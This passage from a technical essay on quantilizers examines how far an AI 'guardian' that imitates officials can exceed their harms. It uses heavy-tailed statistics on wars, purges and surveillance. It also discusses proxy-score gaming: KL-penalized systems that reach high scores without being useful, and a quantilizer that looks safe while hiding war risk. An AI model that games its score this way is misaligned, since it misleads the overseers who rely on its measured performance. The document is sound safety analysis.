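Lindner and colleagues give the simpler example of an AI driving a car on a highway. Inaction is a bad standard there because it leads to a crash, and almost any manoeuvre looks good compared with that.

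Measuring against the starting state instead raises the cost, because any catastrophe that a measure fails to stop then counts as a cost of that measure. If routine measures let through a catastrophe of 10 million units once in every 1,000 attempts, the officials' expected cost rises by 9,000 units to about 10,100. The inaction baseline has a further problem, but only for AIs that are penalized for departing from it. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that such an AI has a reason to undo what it has already done, whatever harm that causes.

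*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a more realistic baseline, the value of the future if nobody deploys the AI and people carry on as before. For a guardian, that means the officials deal with the threat themselves. If their measures would have removed it anyway, the threat no longer affects the comparison, and the officials' expected cost is about 1,089 units in every row of the table. This baseline suits the decision whether to switch the guardian on, though it also treats the officials' usual rate of wars as normal.

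It seems best for the cost bound to count the harm a measure does and give no credit for the catastrophe it prevents. The guardian's score already includes the benefit of prevention, so deducting it from the cost would count it twice. Some cases will remain contentious. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) argues that whether someone has suffered harm depends on a default level of well-being, and that reasonable people can disagree about the default. For example, failing to tip a waiter may be a harm only where waiters expect tips. Similarly, a person quarantined for a month has lost a month of freedom if the default is normal life, but may have lost nothing if the default is catching the disease.

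### Putting liberty and deaths on one scale

Calculating a single cost figure also requires an exchange rate between different kinds of harm. Suppose the officials order a year of surveillance of 50 million people in 0.9% of their decisions, and a war that kills 100,000 people in 0.01% of them. The war adds 10 deaths to the expected cost of a decision. If a year under surveillance is as bad as a millionth of a death, surveillance adds the equivalent of 0.45 deaths, and dividing the total by q = 0.01 gives a bound of 1,045 deaths or their equivalent. If it is as bad as a thousandth of a death, surveillance adds 450, and the bound rises to 46,000.

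Both exchange rates also assume that watching 50 million people is exactly 50 million times as bad as watching one. That is doubtful, because watching everyone lets a government suppress its opposition, which watching one person usually doesn't. Lindner and colleagues similarly conclude that penalties for side effects can't rely only on the size of a change, and that designers still have to specify which changes are bad and how much they matter.

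With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes at most 1,000 expected deaths from war and 45 million expected person-years of surveillance per decision. Because the two harms are counted separately, nobody has to decide how many years of surveillance equal a death, and lives saved by surveillance can't cancel the loss of liberty. But choosing q by weighing the possible loss against the gain in score requires a single figure for the loss, and therefore an exchange rate between deaths and years of surveillance.

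## Why heavy tails bring the worst case close to the bound

With q = 0.01, the bound allows a quantilizer's expected cost to be up to 100 times the officials' average. It approaches this limit only if the hundredth of the officials' actions that it samples from accounts for nearly all of their expected cost. The bound therefore greatly overstates the danger when all actions have about the same cost, but it can be almost exact when a few rare actions account for most of the cost.

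### Heavy tails and the tail index

A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are common enough to supply much or most of its average. The simplest example is a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. If C is the cost of a randomly chosen human action and m is the smallest possible cost, then for any size x of at least m

P(C > x) = (m/x)^a

The exponent a is the *tail index*. Doubling a threshold reduces the probability that a cost exceeds it to a quarter of its previous value when a = 2, and to half when a = 1, so a lower index means a heavier tail. The average cost is a × m/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

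Under an exponential distribution, each extra unit of cost divides the remaining probability by the same factor, so very large costs are much rarer than under a power law with the same average. If both distributions have an average of 3 units and the power law has a = 1.5, the probability of a cost above 30 units is about 1 in 22,000 under the exponential distribution and 1 in 164 under the power law. For a cost above 300 units, the probability is below 10^-40 under the exponential distribution and about 1 in 5,200 under the power law.

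Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, avoids the term "heavy tails" as ambiguous and mostly reserves "fat tails" for power laws and other extreme cases. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses an exponent one higher than the tail index, so its figure of 1.80 for the intensity of wars corresponds to a tail index of 0.80. According to the same paper, few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and usually only the largest values do.

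### The sharpest limit when the costs are known

Suppose analysts know what each action costs and how often officials take it, but not how the proxy score will rank the actions. They can sort the actions from highest to lowest cost and add up their base probabilities until the total reaches q, counting only as much of the last action's probability as they need. The average cost within this fraction, weighted by base probability, is the *worst-fraction mean*. No quantilizer with that q, or any other agent that obeys the ratio cap, can have a higher expected cost.

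The proof reuses the earlier result that, among agents that obey the cap, a quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score. The same argument works for any function, including cost, so the agent with the highest expected cost is the one that samples from the costliest fraction q of actions. A proxy score could rank actions from most to least costly, which would make the quantilizer that agent, so no limit below that agent's expected cost can hold for every proxy score.

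Banks and insurers call the worst-fraction mean expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst fraction of cases. Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, prove that it equals the highest expected loss under any distribution that makes no event more than 1/α times as likely as the original does. Their α corresponds to the quantilizer's q, and their limit on how much likelier an event can become is the ratio cap. In finance, the altered distributions are hypothetical and help a bank allow for errors in its model, whereas a quantilizer actually draws its actions from one of them.

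Expected shortfall has replaced an older measure, value at risk, in the international rules on banks' market risk. Value at risk is the loss that only the worst fraction of cases exceeds, and it doesn't reflect how far they exceed it. For the invented officials, 99 decisions in 100 cost 10 units or less, so their value at risk at the 1% level is 10 units, which leaves out the purges and wars. Their worst-fraction mean at the same level, which includes them, is 109,900 units.

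Herdegen and Munari also prove that the worst-fraction mean of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate worst-fraction means. It can be lower, because the actions that are worst for one kind of harm may not be worst for another. The officials in the earlier example put 50 million people under surveillance in 0.9% of their decisions and start a war that kills 100,000 people in 0.01%. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could order surveillance every time, or go to war in a tenth of its decisions and cause 10,000 expected deaths. It can't do both, because going to war in a tenth of its decisions leaves only nine tenths for surveillance.

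The worst-fraction mean is easy to compare with the cost bound. Let S be the share of the officials' expected cost that comes from their costliest fraction q. Then

worst-fraction mean = S × (officials' expected cost)/q

If the costliest 1% of decisions accounts for 60% of the expected cost, the worst quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost 60 times the officials' average, which is 60% of the bound. A quantilizer's actual expected cost can come close to the bound, which is called *saturation*, only if S is close to 1.

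### How much the average can grow

*Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) derives the mean of the worst fraction q of outcomes for many distributions. This mean is the overall average multiplied by 1 + ln(1/q) for an exponential distribution, and by q^(−1/a) for a power law with tail exponent a above 1.

The power-law formula holds because costs above a threshold also follow a power law with the same index, but with the threshold as the smallest cost. For the costliest fraction q, the threshold is m × q^(−1/a), which is q^(−1/a) times the smallest cost in the whole distribution. The average cost in that fraction is therefore q^(−1/a) times the overall average.

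The table gives this multiplier for several distributions, with the cost bound's 1/q in the last row. In the log-normal row, the logarithm of cost follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

| Distribution of costs | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power law, a = 3 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Exponential | 3.3 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
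| Power law, a = 1.5 | 4.6 | 21.5 | 100 |
| Log-normal | 7.6 | 37 | 138 |
| Power law, a = 1.2 | 6.8 | 46 | 316 |
| Power law, a = 1.1 | 8.1 | 66 | 534 |
| **Cost bound** | **10** | **100** | **1,000** |

At q = 0.01, dividing by q overstates the worst case by a factor of about 18 if costs are exponential, but only about 1.5 if they follow a power law with a = 1.1. As a falls toward 1, the worst-case multiplier approaches the bound of 100. The log-normal row shows that costs don't have to follow a power law to bring the worst case a good part of the way to the bound.

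A heavier tail doesn't always mean a larger multiplier at a given q. At q = 0.01, the power law with a = 3 has a smaller multiplier than the exponential distribution, and its multiplier is larger only when q is below about 1 in 300.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* finds an index of about 1.1 for the largest American fortunes. It calculates that if all wealth followed the same law, the richest 20% of people would own about 86% of it. By the same formula, the richest 1% would own 66%. If costs are concentrated among actions to the same degree, the worst quantilizer with q = 0.01 reaches 66% of its bound.

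The power laws in the table start at the smallest cost, which makes them too optimistic for security work, where nearly all decisions are routine. Suppose 99% of decisions cost 1 unit each and the other 1% follow a power law that starts at 1,000 units, with a = 1.5. The costly decisions average 3,000 units, and the officials' overall average is 30.99. With q = 0.01, the worst-fraction mean is 3,000 units, about 97 times the overall average, compared with 21.5 times in the table for the same index. The multiplier would be the same if every costly decision cost 3,000 units. When a small class of measures does almost all the harm, the worst case is close to the bound even if the harms within that class vary little.

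Knowing the shape of the tail would help designers choose q. In the earlier example with proxy scores from 0 to 100, designers knew only that the scores were too high by at most half a point on average. If they also know how the overestimates are distributed, they can replace the possible loss of 0.5/q with the worst-fraction mean:

| What designers know about the overestimates | Best q | Guaranteed value |
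|---|---:|---:|
| Only their average | 0.1 | 90 |
| Power law, a = 1.1 | 0.085 | 91.0 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 0.029 | 95.6 |
| Exponential | 0.01 | 96.7 |

With exponential errors, it's best to optimize ten times as hard as the cost bound alone would suggest. But when the errors are heavy-tailed, with a tail index of 1.1, knowing their distribution as well as the bound is worth only about one point.

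### The invented officials at the limit

For the invented officials, surveillance, purges and wars together make up exactly 1% of decisions and supply 1,099 of the 1,100.8 units of expected cost. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might sample from exactly these measures, from none of them, or from some of them:

| How the score ranks measures | What the quantilizer does | Expected cost | Share of the bound |
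|---|---|---:|---:|
| Routine measures best | Routine 100% | 1 | 0.001% |
| No relation to the measure | The same as the officials | 1,100.8 | 1% |
| Harsher is better, except that wars come last | Surveillance 90%, purges 9%, coercive 1% | 9,900 | 9% |
| Wars best, then routine measures | Routine 99%, war 1% | 100,001 | 91% |
| Harsher is always better | Surveillance 90%, purges 9%, war 1% | 109,900 | 99.8% |

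In the last row, surveillance contributes 900 units, purges 9,000 and wars 100,000, for a total of 109,900. The bound of 110,080 is only 180 units higher. That gap comes from the routine and coercive measures, which contribute 1.8 units to the officials' average, or 180 after dividing by 0.01. If the officials' costs were exponentially distributed with the same average, even the worst possible score would lead to an expected cost of only about 6,170 units.

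The row in which wars rank first and routine measures second is perhaps more worrying than the last row. That quantilizer orders an inspection or something equally mild 99 times in 100, yet its expected cost is 91% of the bound. It has about a 37% chance of making 100 decisions without starting a war. An observer who saw only those decisions could easily conclude that it was safer than the officials, who sometimes make arrests. Most of the expected cost depends on whether wars are in the top hundredth of the ranking.

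The order of measures within the top hundredth doesn't affect the expected cost. If surveillance, purges and wars rank above everything else, ranking them in that order gives the same expected cost as ranking them in reverse. A score can therefore reach the bound without ranking war as the best measure, though whether real scores rank harsh measures highly at all is a separate question.

### When the average is infinite

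If the tail index is 1 or below, the officials' expected cost is infinite. Dividing it by q leaves it infinite, so the bound still holds but places no limit on the quantilizer's expected cost.

Any actual record of decisions has a finite average cost, but when the distribution's average is infinite, the record's average keeps growing as more decisions are added. The largest of n costs is typically about m × n^(1/a). With a = 0.5, that is 10,000m for a hundred decisions and 100,000,000m for ten thousand, which adds about 100m to the first average and 10,000m to the second. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* concludes that the average of one such sample is not a reliable guide to the next.

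The invented officials are close to this case. From coercive measures upward, the probability that a decision costs at least a given amount falls tenfold each time that amount rises a hundredfold, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.5. Their average cost is finite only because the table stops at a cost of 10 million units. If the officials went to war just as often but one war in ten were a hundred times as costly, the expected cost would rise from 1,100.8 units to about 11,001, and the bound at q = 0.01 from 110,080 to about 1,100,080. If one in ten of those larger wars were a hundred times as costly again, both figures would rise about another tenfold.

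A war can't kill more people than there are, so the average death toll is finite. But with a tail index this low, the average depends mostly on that limit.

Even when the average cost is infinite, the ratio cap limits probabilities, so the tail index of a quantilizer's costs can't be lower than that of the officials' costs.

Other common limits on how far an AI may depart from its source don't ensure this. Developers of language models often use a penalty based on KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so a very rare action can become far more common with little penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, some systems can get arbitrarily high scores under this penalty while being no more useful than the original model, though the penalty works when the errors are light-tailed.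 *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) finds that two other standard measures of the distance between distributions also allow tails heavier than the original's.

The cap on probabilities still allows typical harm to grow by a factor of more than 1/q. With a tail index of 0.5, half of the officials' decisions cause more than 4m of harm. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples from the most harmful hundredth, half of its decisions cause more than 40,000m, which is 10,000 times as much. In the invented example, the officials' median decision is a routine measure that causes 1 unit of harm, while a quantilizer that prefers harsh measures has a median of 1,000. The limit of 100 times as much harm applies to the average, when there is one, and can badly understate the increase for a typical decision.

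When the average harm is infinite, spreading risk can also make a very large loss more likely. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) notes that investors facing such losses are better off holding a single asset than several independent ones. Suppose a government replaces one national guardian with ten independent regional ones, each of which does a tenth as much harm per decision. A very large total would most likely come from a single region, whose guardian would have to draw an outcome ten times as extreme as the national guardian would. This could happen in any of the ten regions, so the chance of a very large total is multiplied by about 10 × 10^(−a). The disaster becomes a tenth as likely when a = 2, but about three times as likely when a = 0.5. The paper adds that models with infinite averages may not be relevant in practice.

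### When disasters count more than proportionally

The cost bound treats a war that kills a million people as exactly as bad as a thousand wars that kill a thousand each. Many people would disagree, since a society can recover from a small disaster more easily than from a very large one. The bound can accommodate them. Let g be any function that turns costs into non-negative numbers. Then g(c(a)) is itself a cost function that is never negative, so the same proof gives

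Σ Q(a) g(c(a)) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) g(c(a))

If g is 1 for costs above some threshold and 0 otherwise, the bound is again the limit on probabilities. If g caps costs at a million units, the bound stays finite even when the true average cost is infinite, but a war that costs a million units then counts the same as the end of civilization.

A risk-averse public would choose a g that grows faster than cost itself, such as cost raised to a power k above 1. With k = 1.5, a disaster twice as large counts as about 2.8 times as bad. Under a power law, the weighted cost exceeds y when the original cost exceeds y^(1/k), so

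P(C^k > y) = (m^k/y)^(a/k)

This is another power law, with tail index a/k, so weighting disasters more heavily has the same effect as giving their sizes a heavier tail. With a = 2 and q = 0.01, the largest possible multiplier is 10 for unweighted costs and about 32 for k = 1.5. For k = 2, the weighted average is infinite, so the bound sets no finite limit. Squaring exponential costs has a much smaller effect, raising the multiplier only from 5.6 to about 16.

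For the invented officials, raising costs to the power 1.5 increases war's share of expected cost from 91% to 99%, so a risk-averse public has even more reason to care whether wars are in the quantilizer's top fraction.

Risk-averse weighting should apply to each possible outcome before averaging. Suppose a war is equally likely to kill nobody and to kill two million people, and the public weights deaths by their square. In units of a million deaths, the square of the average is 1, but the average of the squares, 0 and 4, is 2. Taylor's cost function averages over an action's outcomes, so applying g to that average would give this war half the weight the public does. The bound also holds if g is applied to each outcome before averaging.

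A tail index that gives a finite bound on expected deaths may therefore not give a finite bound on how bad the public considers those deaths. If deaths follow a power law with an index of 1.5, the expected number of deaths is finite and a quantilizer has a meaningful bound on it. But if the public weighs the harm as deaths raised to the power 1.5, the weighted index is 1 and the bound on expected harm is infinite.

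## How large the harms of wars, purges and surveillance are, and how well their average can be known

Battle deaths in wars between states seem to follow a power law with a tail index of about 0.5. With an index that low, the average depends heavily on how large a war can get, and on wars larger than any that have happened. There is much less evidence on purges and surveillance.

### The sizes of wars

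Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) collected data on "deadly quarrels", from murders to world wars, and found that two power laws describe them well. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) gives the exponents as about 2.4 for quarrels with up to about 1,000 dead and 1.5 for larger ones. These exponents describe how common each exact size is, so the tail index is one lower, or about 1.4 for the smaller quarrels and 0.5 for wars. A power law has a finite average only if its tail index is above 1, so the one for wars has no finite average.

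Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, repeated the analysis with modern methods on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, which counts battle deaths and includes only wars with at least 1,000. A power law with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07, and therefore a tail index of about 0.53, fits the 51 wars with 7,061 or more deaths. The fit is plausible, since about 78% of the artificial sets of wars that Clauset drew from the fitted law matched it less closely than the real wars do.

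Under this law, half of the wars above the threshold kill more than about 26,000 people in battle, and about one in 61 kills more than 16.6 million, the Second World War's toll in the data.

*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) reports exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 in three datasets that include civil wars. This support is weaker than it looks because the entries in one dataset are probably single years of conflicts. That dataset has 1,957 entries for 1946 to 2008, far more than the number of wars in that period.

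Civil wars probably have a thinner tail than wars between states. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) counts 38 wars between states since 1946, with an average of 93,334 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, with an average of 20,858. It finds that wars become large mainly by escalating, rather than by starting large or lasting long. In each year of further fighting, a conflict has about a 10% chance of becoming twice as deadly and a 1% chance of becoming at least ten times as deadly. Decreases are about as likely as increases, except that very large civil wars tend to become less deadly.

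This makes it hard to forecast the harm from a single decision to fight. Clauset and colleagues simulated civil wars starting in 2025 in the United States, China, India and Nigeria. Most of the simulated death tolls for each country fell between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Taylor's cost function averages over an action's possible outcomes, so the cost of starting such a war would depend mostly on the upper end of that range.

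The tail also depends on what counts as one action. In *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019) report that the sizes of individual attacks within a war have exponents of around 2.5, while those of whole wars have exponents of 1.5 to 1.7. They simulated 1,000 wars, each with its own exponent near 2.5 and a random number of attacks, and added up the deaths in each. The totals had exponents in the range for real wars, because a few wars combined many attacks with an unusually large share of deadly ones. A quantilizer that chooses single attacks would therefore face a tail index of about 1.5 and a finite average, while one that decides whether to start a war would face an index of about 0.5 and no finite average.

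Data on fifty-one wars can't show that the tail is a power law. A log-normal distribution can have the same median as the power law and the same chance of a war larger than the Second World War. The two differ mainly in the probability of wars larger than any seen so far. If wars have no maximum size, the power law's average is infinite, but the log-normal's is still about 2.5 million deaths.

### How the maximum size determines the average

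The simplest way to give a power law a maximum is to cut it off there and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. With tail index a, smallest size m and maximum H, the average is then

a/(1 − a) × m^a × (H^(1−a) − m^(1−a)) / (1 − (m/H)^a)

When the maximum H is very large, the average grows roughly in proportion to H^(1−a). With a = 0.53, raising the maximum 100-fold raises the average about ninefold. The table applies the formula to Clauset's threshold of 7,061 deaths, using the central estimate of the tail index and the two ends of its margin of error.

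| Tail index | Maximum 80 million | Maximum 800 million | Maximum 8 billion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.46 | 0.94 million | 3.2 million | 11.2 million |
| **0.53** | **0.64 million** | **1.9 million** | **5.6 million** |
| 0.60 | 0.43 million | 1.1 million | 2.8 million |

The median stays between about 22,000 and 32,000 deaths throughout the table, while the average varies by a factor of 26.

With the central estimate and a maximum of 8 billion deaths, wars larger than the Second World War contribute about 95% of the average, and wars with more than a billion deaths alone contribute about 62%. The average rises from 5.6 million to 10.5 million deaths if wars that would have exceeded the maximum are counted as killing exactly 8 billion people instead of being excluded.

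Eight billion seems too high a maximum for battle deaths, since most people aren't soldiers, but 80 million, or 1% of the world's population, is too low to be safe. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?* reports the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's estimate that, if people keep fighting 50 wars per century, there is about a 13% chance that battle deaths in a war in the next hundred years will exceed 1% of the world's population. Clauset's fit implies about 18%. A cost function that includes civilians needs a higher maximum than one that counts only soldiers.

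Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, deal with the maximum more carefully. They study 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and rescale the death tolls to today's population. The results suggest an infinite average, with a tail index of about 0.63, which they reject because no war can kill more people than there are. They therefore stretch the scale of deaths so that the maximum moves to infinity:

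φ(y) = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

Here y is a death toll, L is the smallest toll in the analysis and H is the world's population, 7.2 billion at the time. The formula hardly changes the tolls of ordinary wars but stretches much larger ones. It turns 73 million deaths into about 73.4 million, and 3.6 billion into about 5 billion. Cirillo and Taleb fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the stretched tolls, convert it back to the original scale, and calculate its average, which they call the shadow mean.

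| Smallest conflict included (rescaled deaths) | Observed average | Corrected average | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 12.8 million | 36.8 million | 2.88 |
| 100,000 | 15.2 million | 36.8 million | 2.43 |
| 145,000 | 17.7 million | 36.9 million | 2.08 |
| 300,000 | 22.6 million | 44.1 million | 1.95 |
| 500,000 | 28.8 million | 56.5 million | 1.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 39.5 million | 65.5 million | 1.85 |

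A cost bound based on the observed averages would therefore be too low by a factor of about two or three. Without rescaling to today's population, Cirillo and Taleb find ratios of the estimated true average to the observed average from 1.6 to 7.5.

The correction might have been larger if the rescaled record had not included a war not far below the maximum. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period killed about 19% of the people then alive, equivalent to about 1.35 billion deaths in a population of 7.2 billion. Officials who look only at wars since 1946 have no example of that size.

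Cirillo and Taleb also report that their conclusions don't depend on the exact maximum possible death toll. Raising it from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the corrected average for conflicts above 145,000 deaths from 36.9 to 40.4 million. But that test changes the maximum by only a quarter. A government choosing between maximums of 80 million and 8 billion faces a hundredfold difference, and the choice depends on weapons, alliances and whose deaths it counts.

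### Whether large wars have become rarer

Past wars are a good guide to the expected harm from the officials' actions only if war hasn't changed much. There has been no world war since 1945, and researchers disagree about whether this reflects a real change or luck.

Wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began about every 6 years from 1823 to 1939, but only about every 13 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset tested whether this drop could be luck by simulating histories that kept every war's start date but drew its size at random from the whole record. In 62% of the simulations, some period was at least as long and at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. The postwar pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, likewise found no evidence of a decline in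 unadjusted war sizes between 1816 and 2007.

Fagan and colleagues looked for dates at which the distribution of battle deaths changed, without assuming a shape for it. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and possibly also in the 1830s and 1994. They used two data sets, both raw and adjusted for population, and were most confident in a date when two statistical criteria agreed on it.

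In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel make the strongest case that war has declined. They object that Clauset's data include early wars only between states that Britain or France recognized, and so omit all nineteenth-century wars in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. They instead use Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. These wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year up to 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun from 1951 to 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be below 1 in 10,000.

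The evidence is weaker for large wars. The pre-1950 rate predicts about 40 wars with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, and there were 28, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The results are ambiguous for much larger wars. Spagat and colleagues calculate that even for wars of above-median size, their test has less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% decline, so failing to find a decline is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

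More recent evidence on whether war is declining is mixed. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025) finds a long decline in wars between great powers in Western Europe since 1495, starting well before 1945, but warns against extending this finding to the whole world. *UCDP* (2026), a news release from Uppsala University on its conflict data program, counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since the program's records began in 1946. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, and the war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025.

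Wars in general have probably become less frequent since 1950, but it is much less clear that the largest ones have. This matters less for the cost bound than the assumed maximum death toll of a war. If the fall in the Project Mars figures applied equally to wars of every size, it would reduce the expected cost of war by about 40%. Lowering the maximum from 8 billion to 80 million deaths reduces it by almost 90%. A government that fully accepted the decline could therefore still be unsure of the average by a factor of nine.

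### Purges and mass killings

Purges are harder to study than wars, partly because the government that carries them out often controls the records. Cirillo and Taleb's data include killings of citizens under Stalin and Mao, but these are a few exceptions among mostly wars, so their tail index doesn't show how heavy the tail of purges is.

A single event can sharply raise a year's death toll. Uppsala University counts about 76,500 deaths in 2025 from one-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians. That is more than five times the 2024 figure and the highest since 1994, mainly because of massacres after a paramilitary force captured El Fasher in Sudan. A heavy-tailed distribution would produce jumps like this, but a few yearly totals aren't enough to distinguish a tail index of 0.5 from one of 1.5, and massacres by paramilitary forces aren't the same as purges by officials.

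Counting the dead is also difficult. Fagan and colleagues give the example of the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China. A common estimate is 20 million deaths, and others range from 10 million to 70 million. The Correlates of War data give about 111,000 battle deaths for the only phase they cover. The figures differ partly because some include famine and disease. If the officials' record contained one such event, the choice of estimate could change the record's average harm by a factor of several hundred.

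To test how much such disagreements affect the tail index, Cirillo and Taleb repeatedly drew each death toll at random from between its lowest and highest estimates. The index barely changed. But a stable tail index doesn't determine the average, since doubling every death toll doubles the average and leaves the index the same.

The figure of 100,000 units of harm for each of the invented officials' purges assumes that all purges are equally harmful. If the harms of purges have a tail as heavy as that of wars, the average could be far higher, and there isn't enough evidence to say which assumption is closer to the truth.

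### The harms of surveillance

The best-known measurements of the harm of mass surveillance come from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, used a large network of informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared places on either side of regional borders, where the density of informers differed for administrative reasons. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched places trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes and more unemployment.

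These results show that surveillance can do lasting harm without killing anyone, so a cost function that counts only deaths would leave that harm out. They also give some idea of how large the harm per person might be. But the study compares more spying with less in a single country, so it can't show how harm varies between surveillance programs, which is what a tail index describes.

There is some reason to expect the direct harm of surveillance to have a thinner tail than the harm of war. A program can watch at most everyone in a country, and most of them suffer a small loss. If the worst program watches a hundred times as many people as a typical one and harms each of them ten times as much, it does a thousand times as much direct harm. By comparison, Clauset's fitted distribution includes wars hundreds of thousands of times as deadly as the median war.

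The indirect harm of surveillance has no such limit. A government that has watched everyone knows whom to arrest, so surveillance may make a later purge larger or more likely. In the invented example, if surveillance leads to an additional purge in 1 of 100 cases, its expected cost rises by 1,000 units, which doubles it. The tail of surveillance harm is then as heavy as the tail of purge harm, about which little is known.

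### How often disputes become wars

The probability of war depends on which decisions are counted. *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0* (Maoz, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) describes data on disputes in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Its figures imply about 2,450 disputes from 1816 to 2010, since the 377 with more than two participants are 15.4% of the total. Clauset's 95 wars, from a slightly shorter period, would be about 4% of these disputes.

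The share is higher among more serious confrontations. According to *Revenge of the Experts*, from the University of California conflict research institute IGCC, about a quarter of international crises since 1945 involved no violence, a third led to minor clashes, another quarter to serious clashes, and 17% to full-scale war.

The invented officials choose war in one of every 10,000 decisions. This would match the historical rate at which disputes become wars if that rate were 4% and a government made about 400 routine security decisions per dispute. With fewer routine decisions per dispute, war would make up a larger share of all decisions, even if the government were no more warlike.

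Counting routine decisions can therefore make a quantilizer's limits look stricter than they are. A guardian responding to a particular dispute should copy what officials do in disputes, not on an average day. If officials go to war in 4% of disputes, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could go to war in every dispute, and one with q = 0.1 could do so in about 39% of them. In crises, where officials go to war 17% of the time, even q = 0.1 allows war every time.

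Combining the 4% rate with the sizes of wars gives a rough cost bound from real data. The calculation counts battle deaths on all sides and assumes that the 51 wars above Clauset's threshold (54% of all wars in the data) follow the fitted power law.

| Method of averaging war deaths | Average per war | Expected deaths per dispute | Cost bound, q = 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Observed average since 1946 | 93,334 | 3,600 | 360,000 |
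| Clauset's fit, maximum 80 million | 343,000 | 13,300 | 1.3 million |
| Clauset's fit, maximum 8 billion | 3.0 million | 116,000 | 11.6 million |

The highest bound is about 32 times the lowest, although the quantilizer and the officials are the same in every row. Each figure also treats past governments as the trusted source. A designer would presumably pick more careful officials, but careful officials have fought few wars, so their average harm is even harder to estimate.

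### Estimating the bound from a finite record

Suppose the designers have a record of 1,000 decisions by the invented officials. They know the cost of every measure, and the record happens to show the true frequencies of everything except war. They still have to estimate how often war happens:

| Wars in the record | Chance of such a record | Estimated expected cost | Estimated bound, q = 0.01 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
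| 0 | 90.5% | 100.8 | 10,080 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 10,100.8 | 1,010,080 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 20,100.8 | 2,010,080 |
| **True values** | | **1,100.8** | **110,080** |

The estimate is usually about eleven times too low and otherwise at least nine times too high. It is correct on average across all possible records, but designers have only one. Cirillo and Taleb's corrected averages similarly exceed the observed ones because most finite records lack the events that account for most of the average.

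About 37% of records of 1,000 decisions contain neither a purge nor a war. The bound estimated from such a record is about 1,080 units, 1% of the true figure.

A record of 1,000 decisions without a war cannot rule out a war rate of 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, because the chance of seeing no wars at that rate would be about 5%. The expected cost would then be about 30,100 units and the bound about 3 million. The same record is therefore consistent with bounds from 10,080 to about 3 million.

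A longer record narrows this range slowly. To know the war rate to within about 20%, the designers need a record that includes around 25 wars, or 250,000 of these officials' decisions. Governments, weapons and alliances would all change over that time, so the early part of the record might be of little use for estimating the present rate.

These calculations also assume that each decision is independent of the others, which is optimistic. Clauset finds that wars worldwide begin at a roughly constant rate, but *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) finds that the gaps between conflicts involving the same two states follow a power law. This makes long quiet periods common, even between states that will fight again. When wars come in clusters, 1,000 peaceful decisions from one quiet period give less information about the average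 harm than 1,000 independent ones.

The designers could pool the records of many governments to include more wars, but they would then be averaging over governments they may not trust. An average that includes Stalin's government will overstate the harm from a modern democracy's decisions. But leaving out every government that did something terrible will understate the expected harm from trusting officials who haven't done so yet.

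The average size of wars is even harder to estimate. With a tail index of 0.53, the observed average tends to keep rising as more wars are recorded, until wars begin to approach the maximum possible size.

### Errors in a model of the officials

A quantilizer that copies a trained model of the officials adds another source of error. Training usually scores such a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each decision the officials actually made. For the invented officials, a model that makes war a tenth as likely as it really is loses about 0.00014 points per decision. A model that predicts coercive measures 20% of the time instead of 9% loses about 0.045 points, over 300 times as much. Training therefore penalizes errors about common coercive measures far more than errors about war.

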